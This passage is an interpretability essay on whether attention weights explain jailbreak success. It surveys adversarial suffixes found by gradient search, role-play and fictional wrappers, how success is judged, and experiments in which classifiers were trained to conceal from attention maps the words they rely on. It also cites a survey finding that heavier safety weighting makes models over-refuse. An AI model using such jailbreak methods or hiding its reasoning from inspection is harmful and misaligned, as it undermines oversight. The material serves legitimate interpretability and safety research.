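# Can attention weights explain why jailbreaks succeed?

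## Attention, refusal and jailbreaks: what has to be explained

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks have been around since the first public release of ChatGPT, and researchers know far more about which ones work than about why. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the specific reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

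One popular explanation for why jailbreaks succeed involves attention, the part of a language model that carries information from one word of the text to another. Attention produces numbers called attention weights, which anyone with access to the model's internals can read and draw as a heat-map over the prompt. If the weights on the harmful request drop whenever a jailbreak works, that may or may not show that the model overlooked the request. The answer depends on what the weights measure, and on what counts as a successful jailbreak and as an explanation.

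### How a transformer moves information

Today's chat models are mostly transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the "residual stream". Each layer adds its output to that vector, and earlier outputs stay there unless a later layer cancels them. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to score every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the layers' outputs are added together and the sum is multiplied by a matrix to produce the scores, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues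 (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can split the score of any one token, such as one that opens a refusal, into contributions from each component of the model.

A layer has a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position without looking at any other position, and many attention heads, which work in parallel to copy information from earlier positions to later ones. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) notes that nothing else in the architecture moves information between positions. A request in the middle of a prompt can therefore affect the first word of the reply only through attention heads. In a chat model, a few fixed formatting tokens, called chat-template tokens, come between the user's message and the reply. The model produces its first word from the last of these tokens, so that position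 is a natural place to measure attention.

For each token position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Then $q_i = W_Q x_i$, $k_i = W_K x_i$ and $v_i = W_V x_i$, where the $W$ matrices are fixed after training and differ from head to head. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ (or to itself) is

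$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the products from growing so large that training stalls. The rest of the formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

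An attention weight is a share of a fixed total, so each added token lowers the weights of the others. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's weight to 0.40, although its score is still 2.

The head then uses the weights to mix the value vectors, and passes the mixture through an output matrix $W_O$:

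$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

The head adds this output to the residual stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula contains two separable operations. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head copies from, and the attention weight describes only this choice. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies and in what form.

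Even BERT, a small transformer by present standards, has 144 heads, and each head has a weight for every pair of positions it can connect. Any measure of "the model's attention to the request" is therefore a summary of many weights, and researchers must choose how to combine them. In *Attention Slipping*, for example, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) add up the weights from the last input token to all the tokens of the harmful request, separately for each head in each layer.

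### Refusal and the two main families of jailbreak

Developers train a chat model first to predict text from a large and varied corpus, then to follow instructions, and then to avoid harmful replies. The safety stage usually relies on human preferences or on feedback from another AI model. Among other things, it teaches the model to refuse, which means replying that it won't help. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that giving safety feedback more weight often makes models refuse too much and help too little.

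*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack by comparing two prompts. The original prompt P is a request the model should refuse, and the attacker submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. An explanation of a successful jailbreak must therefore identify what it is about the difference between the prompts that leads the model to refuse P but comply with P′.

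In the studies that matter most for the attention question, the difference is either an adversarial suffix or a wrapper. An adversarial suffix is a string that an automatic search finds and the attacker places after the request. *Snare* (2026), a paper about defences, traces the method to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that uses the model's own gradients to guide the search towards strings that make a harmful reply more probable. A wrapper is ordinary language around the request. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy written to help detect jailbreaks, groups several wrappers into one family: role-play, fictional settings, and scenarios that make the request look less risky than it is.

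*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks into human-written and optimised ones. This division doesn't match the one between wrappers and suffixes, because the optimised group includes a method that evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. For attention, the position of the added text matters more than whether a person or a machine wrote it. A GCG suffix sits between the request and the reply, whereas a wrapper may put text on both sides of the request.

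### Who decides that a jailbreak succeeded

Most papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge marks as harmful compliance. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier, another language model with written instructions, or a short program that searches the reply for stock refusal phrases. Early work often used phrase searches, but they measure compliance poorly because a reply can contain no refusal and still be useless.

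Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much an attack's measured success depends on how the replies are scored. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results with several judges. Attacks that translate the request into a little-used language succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to phrase matching, but in only 4 according to a language model that scored the replies for refusal, specificity and convincingness. The researchers examined 50 of the replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The gap is smaller for adversarial suffixes but still large. On Vicuna, GCG scored 90% with phrase matching and 34% with the stricter judge.

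Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of disagreement does not show which judge is wrong. Finding that out requires human labels. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic judges with human labels on two datasets. The best agreed with people on 92% and 95% of replies. On the dataset that leaves out plain refusals, and so keeps only the harder cases, one widely used judge had a precision of 65%, so human annotators had labelled about a third of its reported "successes" as failures.

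The number of tries matters too. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give roughly a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without any jailbreak, and the stricter judge found at least one success for half of the requests. So "the model refuses P" is a statement about probabilities, and explaining a jailbreak often means explaining why a small probability of success became a large one.

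*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) states the general point in terms of measurement theory. Researchers care about success by some ideal standard, and the judge is an imperfect instrument for detecting it. Two success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the instruments measure those quantities validly.

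Mislabeled successes are a particular problem for claims about attention. Suppose a study uses phrase matching to sort prompts into successes and failures, and finds less attention to the harmful request in the successes. In some of those successes, the model may have lost track of the request and produced something harmless. Low attention to the request would be unsurprising in those cases and wouldn't explain harmful compliance.

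### Three questions behind "why did it succeed?"

Someone who asks why a jailbreak succeeded may want to know which part of the prompt mattered. Perhaps a single sentence in the text around the harmful request prevents refusal, and much of the rest has no effect. Researchers can test this without examining the model's internals, by deleting or replacing parts of the prompt and checking whether the model refuses again.

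A different question is which path inside the model carried the effect. The added text changed the vectors at its own positions, some attention heads copied information from there to later positions, and by the last position the score of a refusal had fallen. An answer would name the heads, layers or residual stream directions involved. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the two questions in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. They explain that methods that rank inputs by importance identify which inputs matter but leave open how the model processes them.

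The remaining question is why training left that route open. Wei and colleagues offer two hypotheses. In "competing objectives", a prompt creates a conflict between the model's safety training and its training to follow instructions and continue text fluently. In "mismatched generalization", the prompt falls within the range of what the model learned from its huge general corpus but outside the much narrower range that safety training covered. They cite as evidence that attacks they built on these two principles did better than the improvised ones then in circulation. Both hypotheses concern objectives and data, and either could have produced the same attention weights in the finished model, so a map of those weights cannot decide between them.

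Researchers use attention weights to answer the questions about the prompt and the route, often both at once. Hu and colleagues give the simplest account. As the attacker refines the text around the harmful request, the model pays less attention to the request. The request then no longer triggers the model's safety mechanisms as it normally would, and the model complies.

This explanation combines three claims. The first is that the added text lowers the attention weights on the request. The second is that the lower weights reduce how much information about the request's harmfulness reaches the positions where the reply begins. The third is that refusal does not start because that information is missing. Work on the "refusal direction", a direction in the residual stream that controls refusal, makes the third claim more concrete. Heat-maps give direct evidence about the first claim only.

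A successful jailbreak produces an answer to the harmful request, often a specific one, so the model must still be using what the request says. Attention therefore cannot simply have moved away from the request. The account must also explain how the information needed to write the answer gets through while the information that would trigger refusal does not, and a total of attention weights over the request does not distinguish the two.

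### What makes an explanation faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

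They conclude that human opinion about whether an explanation looks right is no evidence of its faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They regard a heat-map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which researchers should test like any other claim, for example by erasing the parts it marks as important. They also doubt that any explanation of a large network will be perfectly faithful, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and type of input.

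The attention-based account of jailbreaks sounds very plausible because people get distracted, and a long, strange prompt looks like something that would distract a person. This resemblance is a reason for extra care, because it would make an attention heat-map convincing even if the weights played no part in the jailbreak's success.

Testing the claim requires intervention as well as observation. Researchers observe an attention weight by recording its value while the model runs as usual, and intervene by setting the weight, or some other internal quantity, to a chosen value and seeing what happens to the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how research on attention moved from visualizing the weights to disabling the heads, largely because the visualizations could not separate causes from correlates.

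If attention to the request falls whenever a jailbreak works, three explanations would fit the same attention heat-map. The fall may have caused the loss of refusal. The jailbreak's added text may instead have had two separate effects, taking up a share of the attention and suppressing refusal by another route. Or an early change in how the model represents the request may have suppressed refusal and, as a side effect, redirected attention in later layers, because queries in those layers depend on what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream.

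Researchers can test whether lower attention weights on a harmful request cause a jailbreak to succeed by changing those weights directly. They can leave the jailbreak prompt as it is, raise the weights on the request to their former level and check whether the model refuses again. They can also lower the weights on a harmful request without any jailbreak text and check whether refusal disappears. Even a clear result would leave some uncertainty about the mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that changing a behaviour by intervention supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism that normally produces it.

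## Tests of attention as explanation in text classifiers

Researchers developed most tests of attention as an explanation on text classifiers in 2019 and 2020, years before anyone applied the idea to jailbreaks. Papers of the time routinely highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reasons for a prediction. Kadem and Zheng attribute this habit to the weights forming an explicit map over the words, whereas the recurrent networks of the period otherwise offered only opaque internal states. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a serious use of such maps, an audit of occupation classifiers for gender bias in which the auditors took attention on words such as "she" and "he" to indicate which words were most predictive.

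Most of the classifiers in the dispute have the same three parts. An encoder turns each word into a vector. It is usually a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text one word at a time in both directions and carries a running state along, so the vector $h_t$ at word $t$ can hold information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer then gives each position one weight $\alpha_t$, and the weights add up to 1. The last part computes the prediction from the weighted sum:

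$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is a vector fixed after training, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Attention-based explanation is much easier in this setting than in a chat model, because each text has only one set of weights, with no heads or layers to choose among, and the prediction uses those weights directly.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

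*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) proposes two properties that attention weights should have if they faithfully explain a prediction. The weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters. Different weights should also lead to different predictions, because otherwise they would explain the same prediction equally well. Jain and Wallace looked for both in classifiers of film reviews, news, tweets and hospital records, and in models that answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

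They used two standard measures for the first property. The gradient measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

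On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the average tau between attention and gradients was 0.40 for one class and 0.38 for the other. If no words are tied, a tau of 0.40 means that the two rankings agree on 70% of word pairs. The correlation with leave-one-out scores was a little lower, at 0.34 and 0.33. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation with gradients was only 0.08 and 0.13.

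Jain and Wallace then replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. The correlation with gradients rose to 0.69 on SST and to about 0.65 on the hockey and baseball posts. They suspected that the recurrent encoder had weakened the correlation. The attention layer gives weights to vectors that may depend on every word, but the heat-map displays those weights on the original words. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, illustrate this with a vector at the word "movie" that is only 80% "movie", with the rest from "the" and "good", so a high weight on the vector does not show that the word "movie" mattered.

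Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth for importance, and that it is unclear how strongly attention should correlate with them. They also granted that a long tail of irrelevant words, ranked almost at random, could lower tau. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on almost every dataset those two agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either.

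That defence does not hold up well for transformers. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five newer explanation methods with one another and with attention, on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. On the LSTM, the five methods agreed with each other at an average tau of 0.43 and with attention at 0.18, which fits the earlier result. On DistilBERT, they agreed with each other at only 0.11 and with an attention-based score at 0.17, so each of the newer methods would fail the correlation test too. The paper concludes that agreement between rankings does not measure an explanation's quality unless the true ranking is known. The correlation between attention and gradients in a chat model, whether high or low, would therefore be only weak evidence for or against attention as an explanation.

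### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the trained classifier and its word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In the permutation test, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. This change was often tiny, even in texts where one word had originally received a large share of the attention.

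They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction practically unchanged. To measure how different two sets of weights are, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical sets and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets share no words. The search looks for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that

$$\text{maximize } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

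For many texts, the search found weights that were close to the maximum distance from the originals. In one example, the classifier scored a hostile film review at 0.01, or almost certainly negative. The original weights emphasized the word "waste", as a reader would expect. The search moved the emphasis to "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat-map that highlights "waste" is misleading.

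The main exception was a task Jain and Wallace call Diabetes, in which the classifier decides whether a hospital discharge summary carries the billing code for the disease. When the classifier had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output greatly, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. They guess that a few words are nearly conclusive evidence of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply once those words lose their weight. For summaries without the diagnosis, very different weights again gave the same answer.

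Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, worked out why shuffling so often makes no difference. Because the weights add up to 1 and the last part of the classifier is linear up to $\sigma$, the score for the whole text is a weighted average of the scores that each position would get alone:

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

Suppose a text has three words, scored separately at 3.0, 2.8 and 3.1. Any attention weights will give a total between 2.8 and 3.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%. If the scores are instead 6, 0 and 0, moving the weight off the first word lowers the predicted probability from nearly 100% to 50%.

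Tutek and Šnajder found that ordinary LSTM classifiers resemble the first case. The encoder had spread the evidence so widely that most positions, even those of neutral words, would have produced nearly the final prediction by themselves. They then added a training penalty that kept each position's vector close to the vector of its own word. On SST, this hardly changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (83.5 against 84.2, out of 100), but shuffling the attention weights now lowered the score by 18 points instead of 5. On long film reviews from IMDb, the drop from shuffling grew from 13 points to 43. On Diabetes, any change to the weights brought the F1 score down to 0.

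So the insensitivity Jain and Wallace found came largely from the encoder. An attention layer can have little influence on the output simply because its inputs have become interchangeable.

### Removing the most attended text

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the original words, by their importance to the decision. They set some weights to zero, scaled up the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier chose a different category. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, which never happened during the classifier's training.

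They first tested models that compute attention over the sentences of a document, removing one sentence at a time. Removing the most attended sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one, as it should if attention reflects importance. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. In only 8% to 12%, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not. This may be partly because documents are repetitive. A question about sport probably mentions sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

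Serrano and Smith dealt with this redundancy by removing items cumulatively, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip the decision after few removals. They ranked items by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and in random order. The attention ranking usually needed fewer removals than the random order. But in every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did.

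The number of removals needed was also surprisingly large. In models that compute attention over all the words of a document, often hundreds of them, the decision often flipped only after many of the tiny weights had been removed too. A heat-map highlights the few words with the largest weights, but in these cases the decision stayed the same without them.

The encoder mattered here too. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side, the flips came much sooner. With no encoder, the flips came even sooner, and attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients, or better.

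Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and should not be used to justify a decision. They note that they tested only the last attention layer and did not study models with several heads or with self-attention, in which positions in a text attend to one another. They also warn that a flipped decision is too crude a signal for a language model, where almost any change might alter the next word.

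### "An" explanation or "the" explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but made two objections to the experiments with alternative weights.

One objection to Jain and Wallace's test concerns the source of the alternative weights. In a trained classifier, the attention layer computes the weights from the text, and it learned to do so together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, without using the attention layer. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce those weights, so they do not show that a rival model could make the same predictions for different reasons. Jain and Wallace had conceded part of this objection, noting that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative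 weights.

The other objection is to the demand that an explanation be the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention offers *an* explanation of a prediction and need not offer *the* explanation. A classifier compresses a review, which averages 179 words in IMDb, into a single number, so many weightings are bound to give the same result. Their existence doesn't make the weighting that the model computed a false explanation. Jain and Wallace hold that if several explanations are correct, a good explanation should display all of them, though they accept that some users may be content with one that is sufficient.

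Which side is right depends on what a heat-map is meant to show. Other possible weightings don't matter if it is meant to show where the classifier took its information from for a given prediction. But if the claim is that the classifier made the prediction *because* the weight was on certain words, it matters a great deal that the prediction would have been the same with the weight elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this. They find the exclusivity requirement well defined under this stricter sense of explanation, and they designed four tests to apply it more fairly.

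Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test was a baseline in which they trained the same classifiers with the attention weights frozen at equal values for every word. On IMDb the F1 score was 0.879, against 0.902 with learned weights, and on a set of news articles it was 0.960 against 0.964. Only the two hospital tasks showed a larger loss, from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia, which separates acute from chronic cases. If a classifier does as well without learned attention, shuffling its weights proves nothing about attention in general. They write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped the two news tasks from the remaining tests.

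Next they measured how much the attention weights vary with the random starting point alone, by training the same model eight times from different ones. The weights stayed fairly similar on SST. For summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, retraining alone produced very different weights, so finding different weights by a deliberate search is less impressive there.

The third test asks whether the weights carry information that another model can use. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a diagnostic classifier that processes each word separately and imposed a fixed set of weights on it. Its F1 scores depended heavily on where the weights came from:

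| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the diagnostic classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The diagnostic classifier performed better on all four tasks with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights evidently highlight words that are informative on their own.

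The "adversarial LSTM" in the last row comes from the fourth test, which answers the objection about detached weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as far from the first model's as possible. Its loss for each text is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

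where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. TVD (total variation distance) measures the gap between their predictions, KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures the gap between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different weights.

Such models exist. On IMDb, one had an average JSD of 0.405 from the original weights and still reached an F1 of 0.906. Raising $\lambda$ until the weights were almost as different as possible (a JSD of 0.691) lowered F1 only to 0.888. On Diabetes, the same degree of difference lowered F1 much more, from about 0.78 to 0.645. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these results should concern anyone who wants to treat attention as the one true explanation of a prediction. They also point out that using detached weights had made alternatives seem much easier to find than they are.

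"Attention is not not Explanation" takes the adversarial weights' poor performance in the diagnostic classifier as evidence that they are worse explanations, but there is another possible reading. On IMDb, the adversarial LSTM predicted well with its unusual weights, while the diagnostic classifier did worse with them than with equal weights. The LSTM had probably moved information about the informative words to the positions it gave weight to, which the diagnostic classifier could not do. If so, the adversarial weights accurately show which vectors the LSTM used, but not which words mattered. The diagnostic test rewards weights that match informative words, which is useful but doesn't show how the original model reached its answer.

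Tutek and Šnajder had trouble with the fourth test too. A model that has to copy another's predictions, including its mistakes, tends to exploit the same patterns in the data, which narrows the search for alternative weights. They also could not tell whether a very different set of weights was a bad explanation or another good one, because they did not know which words justify a label.

### Classifiers that hide what they use

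Pruthi and colleagues asked a more pointed question: can a classifier depend on certain words while giving them almost no attention? They marked a set of "impermissible" words in each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{t \in I} \alpha_t\right)$$

where $I$ contains the positions of the impermissible words. The penalty is close to zero when those words get no attention, and grows without limit as they approach all of it. The finished model computes its own weights in the normal way, so the objection about detached weights doesn't apply.

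The clearest case is the task of labeling short biographies by the gender of their pronouns. BERT classified every biography correctly with the pronouns present and 73% when they were removed. Without a penalty on attention to the pronouns, the head that attended to them most put 99.7% of its attention on them. After training with the penalty, every head put less than 0.001% of its attention on them. Accuracy was still 99.8%, far above the 73% reached without the pronouns, so the classifier was still using them.

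Pruthi and colleagues traced how simpler classifiers did this. In the LSTM, information about the pronouns leaked into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention layer. When they set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero, the LSTM still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. A classifier without an encoder, which has no such leak, fell to about 50% after the same change. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, so they contributed substantially even with tiny weights.

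The method did not always work. On a sentiment task with irrelevant sentences added, the simplest classifier became inaccurate when its attention moved away from the review, while BERT remained about 90% accurate with misleading weights. Outside classification, a recurrent model that learned to reverse sequences remained 99.8% accurate with only 0.01% of its attention on the input tokens that determined each output. A version without attention reached 84%.

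To test whether people would notice, the researchers also showed three graduate students biographies that a classifier had labelled "physician" or "surgeon", with words highlighted by attention weight, and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary weights and none with manipulated weights, although the classifier relied on gender for its accuracy in both cases. They rated the trustworthiness of the manipulated highlights at 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 4, not far below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. Three people are too few for a precise figure, but their answers were nearly unanimous.

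The experiment shows that the inference from little attention to little influence, which many readers of heat-maps take for granted, can fail completely in a working model. The attention account of jailbreaks depends on the same inference. If added text lowers the attention weights on a harmful request, information about the request may still pass through the vectors of other tokens. The experiment doesn't show that chat models' weights are deceptive, because nobody trains those models to hide their attention to harmful requests.

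### Weights without a sign

An attention weight is never negative, so it can indicate that a classifier used a word, but not whether the word made the prediction more or less likely. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) call the direction of this effect polarity, and argue that earlier tests overlooked it because they checked only whether large weights go with large effects.

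One example is a restaurant review that praises the "good service" and complains of "horrible garbage". The classifier labels the review negative. An attention map highlights both phrases in the same colour, so a reader would think the praise contributed to the negative label, even though it worked against it.

Their test takes the most heavily weighted item $x^*$ in an input and measures how the model's confidence in its original prediction changes without it:

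$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

A positive $\Delta C$ means that the item supported the prediction, and a negative one means that the item worked against it. Liu and colleagues count it as a violation when an explanation presents an item with a negative $\Delta C$ as a reason for the prediction, because the explanation has the direction wrong. Removing text can leave an input unlike anything in the training data, so they averaged over three methods of removal: deleting the item, masking its attention, and replacing it with a blank token.

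Raw attention weights often failed as explanations. The item with the highest weight worked against the prediction in 31% of cases on restaurant and shop reviews, 28% on news articles, and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which is positive if a larger weight would raise the score of the predicted class, cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Using only the gradient's sign gave much of the improvement. These failures became more common as the researchers added layers, and even the gradient-corrected method did worse on transformers than on simpler models.

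Explaining a jailbreak requires knowing whether an attention head makes refusal more or less likely, as well as how large its effect is. The words of a harmful request can push a chat model towards refusal, because they signal harm, and towards compliance, because they are an instruction. A head with a high weight on the request might contribute to either, and a heat-map of the weights doesn't show which. A drop in that weight could therefore make refusal less likely or more likely.

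### From classifiers to chat models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that differ from today's chat models in ways that affect the conclusions. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the debate and lists mostly classification tasks and LSTMs, with only a few studies of models that have many attention heads. It also describes work suggesting that attention over a single text in a recurrent classifier acts as little more than a gate on each word, and that this doesn't hold for self-attention.

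The finding that attention hardly matters to the output is the least likely to transfer to chat models. An LSTM can move information between words without attention, so its attention layer can be close to redundant, whereas a transformer depends on its attention heads for this. When Neely and colleagues made all the attention weights uniform, accuracy on a task of comparing two sentences fell from 80.7% to 80.4% for the LSTM and from 87.1% to 77.0% for DistilBERT. DistilBERT lost only about one point on film reviews, which can be classified fairly well by counting positive and negative words. Writing a specific answer to a specific request is more like comparing sentences than classifying reviews, so a chat model probably needs its learned attention. Its output may still not be sensitive to any particular head, since other heads may carry the same information.

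The specific correlations, violation rates and counts of removals before a flip don't transfer either. Serrano and Smith's worry about decision flips is less serious for jailbreaks than for text generation in general, because refusing or complying is again a choice between two outcomes.

The problem of mixed vectors carries over to chat models and is probably worse there. In every comparison that varied the encoder, attention weights were a poorer guide to the original words when the encoder did more mixing between words. In Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary experiments with deeper LSTMs, shuffling the weights lowered F1 on SST by 5.0 points with one layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three. A chat model has dozens of layers, and each mixes information across positions.

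The argument about exclusivity also applies, in modified form, to studies of jailbreaks. These studies use the weights that the model actually computed, so they don't have to rule out many invented alternatives. But they usually claim that the model complied *because* attention moved away from the request, which implies that it would not have complied if attention had stayed. Researchers can legitimately test this by setting weights by hand, so long as they present the result as evidence about whether the output depends on attention and not as a rival explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter's baselines also apply. A fall in attention to the request means little until someone has measured how much attention falls when harmless text of the same length surrounds the request, or when a jailbreak fails.

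Pruthi and colleagues' result and the polarity problem are the findings that apply most directly to chat models, because neither depends on a recurrent encoder. BERT, a transformer, used words that no head gave more than a trace of attention. The polarity problem arises in any model with softmax attention, because softmax weights are never negative. A weight from the last input token to a word of the request does not show what the vector at that word's position contains by then, or which way it pushes the reply.

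## What an attention weight leaves out in a transformer

An attention weight is only one of two factors in what a head copies from a position. To separate them, start from the equation for a head's output. The output matrix acts on each value vector separately, so it can move inside the sum:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$$

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) write an attention head's output as a sum of vectors $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, one for each position $j$. The formula here omits their bias terms. The weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ and the transformed value $f(x_j)$ both depend on $x_j$, but through different matrices, so a position can have a large weight and a tiny transformed value.

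### Weight and contribution

Suppose that some direction in the residual stream promotes refusal, so that a head makes refusal more likely when its output points along that direction and less likely when it points the opposite way. A token's contribution to refusal through this head is its weight times the projection of its transformed value on the direction. Take a head that divides its attention between two tokens:

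| Token | Attention weight | Projection of transformed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.08 |
| B | 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.40 |
| Total | 1.0 | | −0.32 |

The head pushes against refusal because of token B, but a heat-map would highlight token A, which has four times B's weight. Suppose that different text earlier in the prompt changes the vector at B so that its projection becomes +2.0. With the same weights, the total is +0.48, so the head now promotes refusal even though the heat-map is unchanged.

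Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring the length of $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$ instead of the weight alone, and they tested this on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had found that many BERT heads put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, although changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. The lengths explain why, since the heads with the largest weights on the separator tended to copy the shortest vectors from it (the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed value $f(x_j)$ was −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so a word's weight gives almost no indication of the length of its transformed value.

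BERT also reduces the contribution of common words in a way that attention heat-maps can't show. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed value vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's rarity had almost no relation to its attention weight (0.06).

A vector's length is still not enough to explain a refusal. Vectors with projections of −2.0 and +2.0 onto the refusal-promoting direction can have the same length, and a long vector at right angles to that direction contributes nothing along it.

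### Positions are not words

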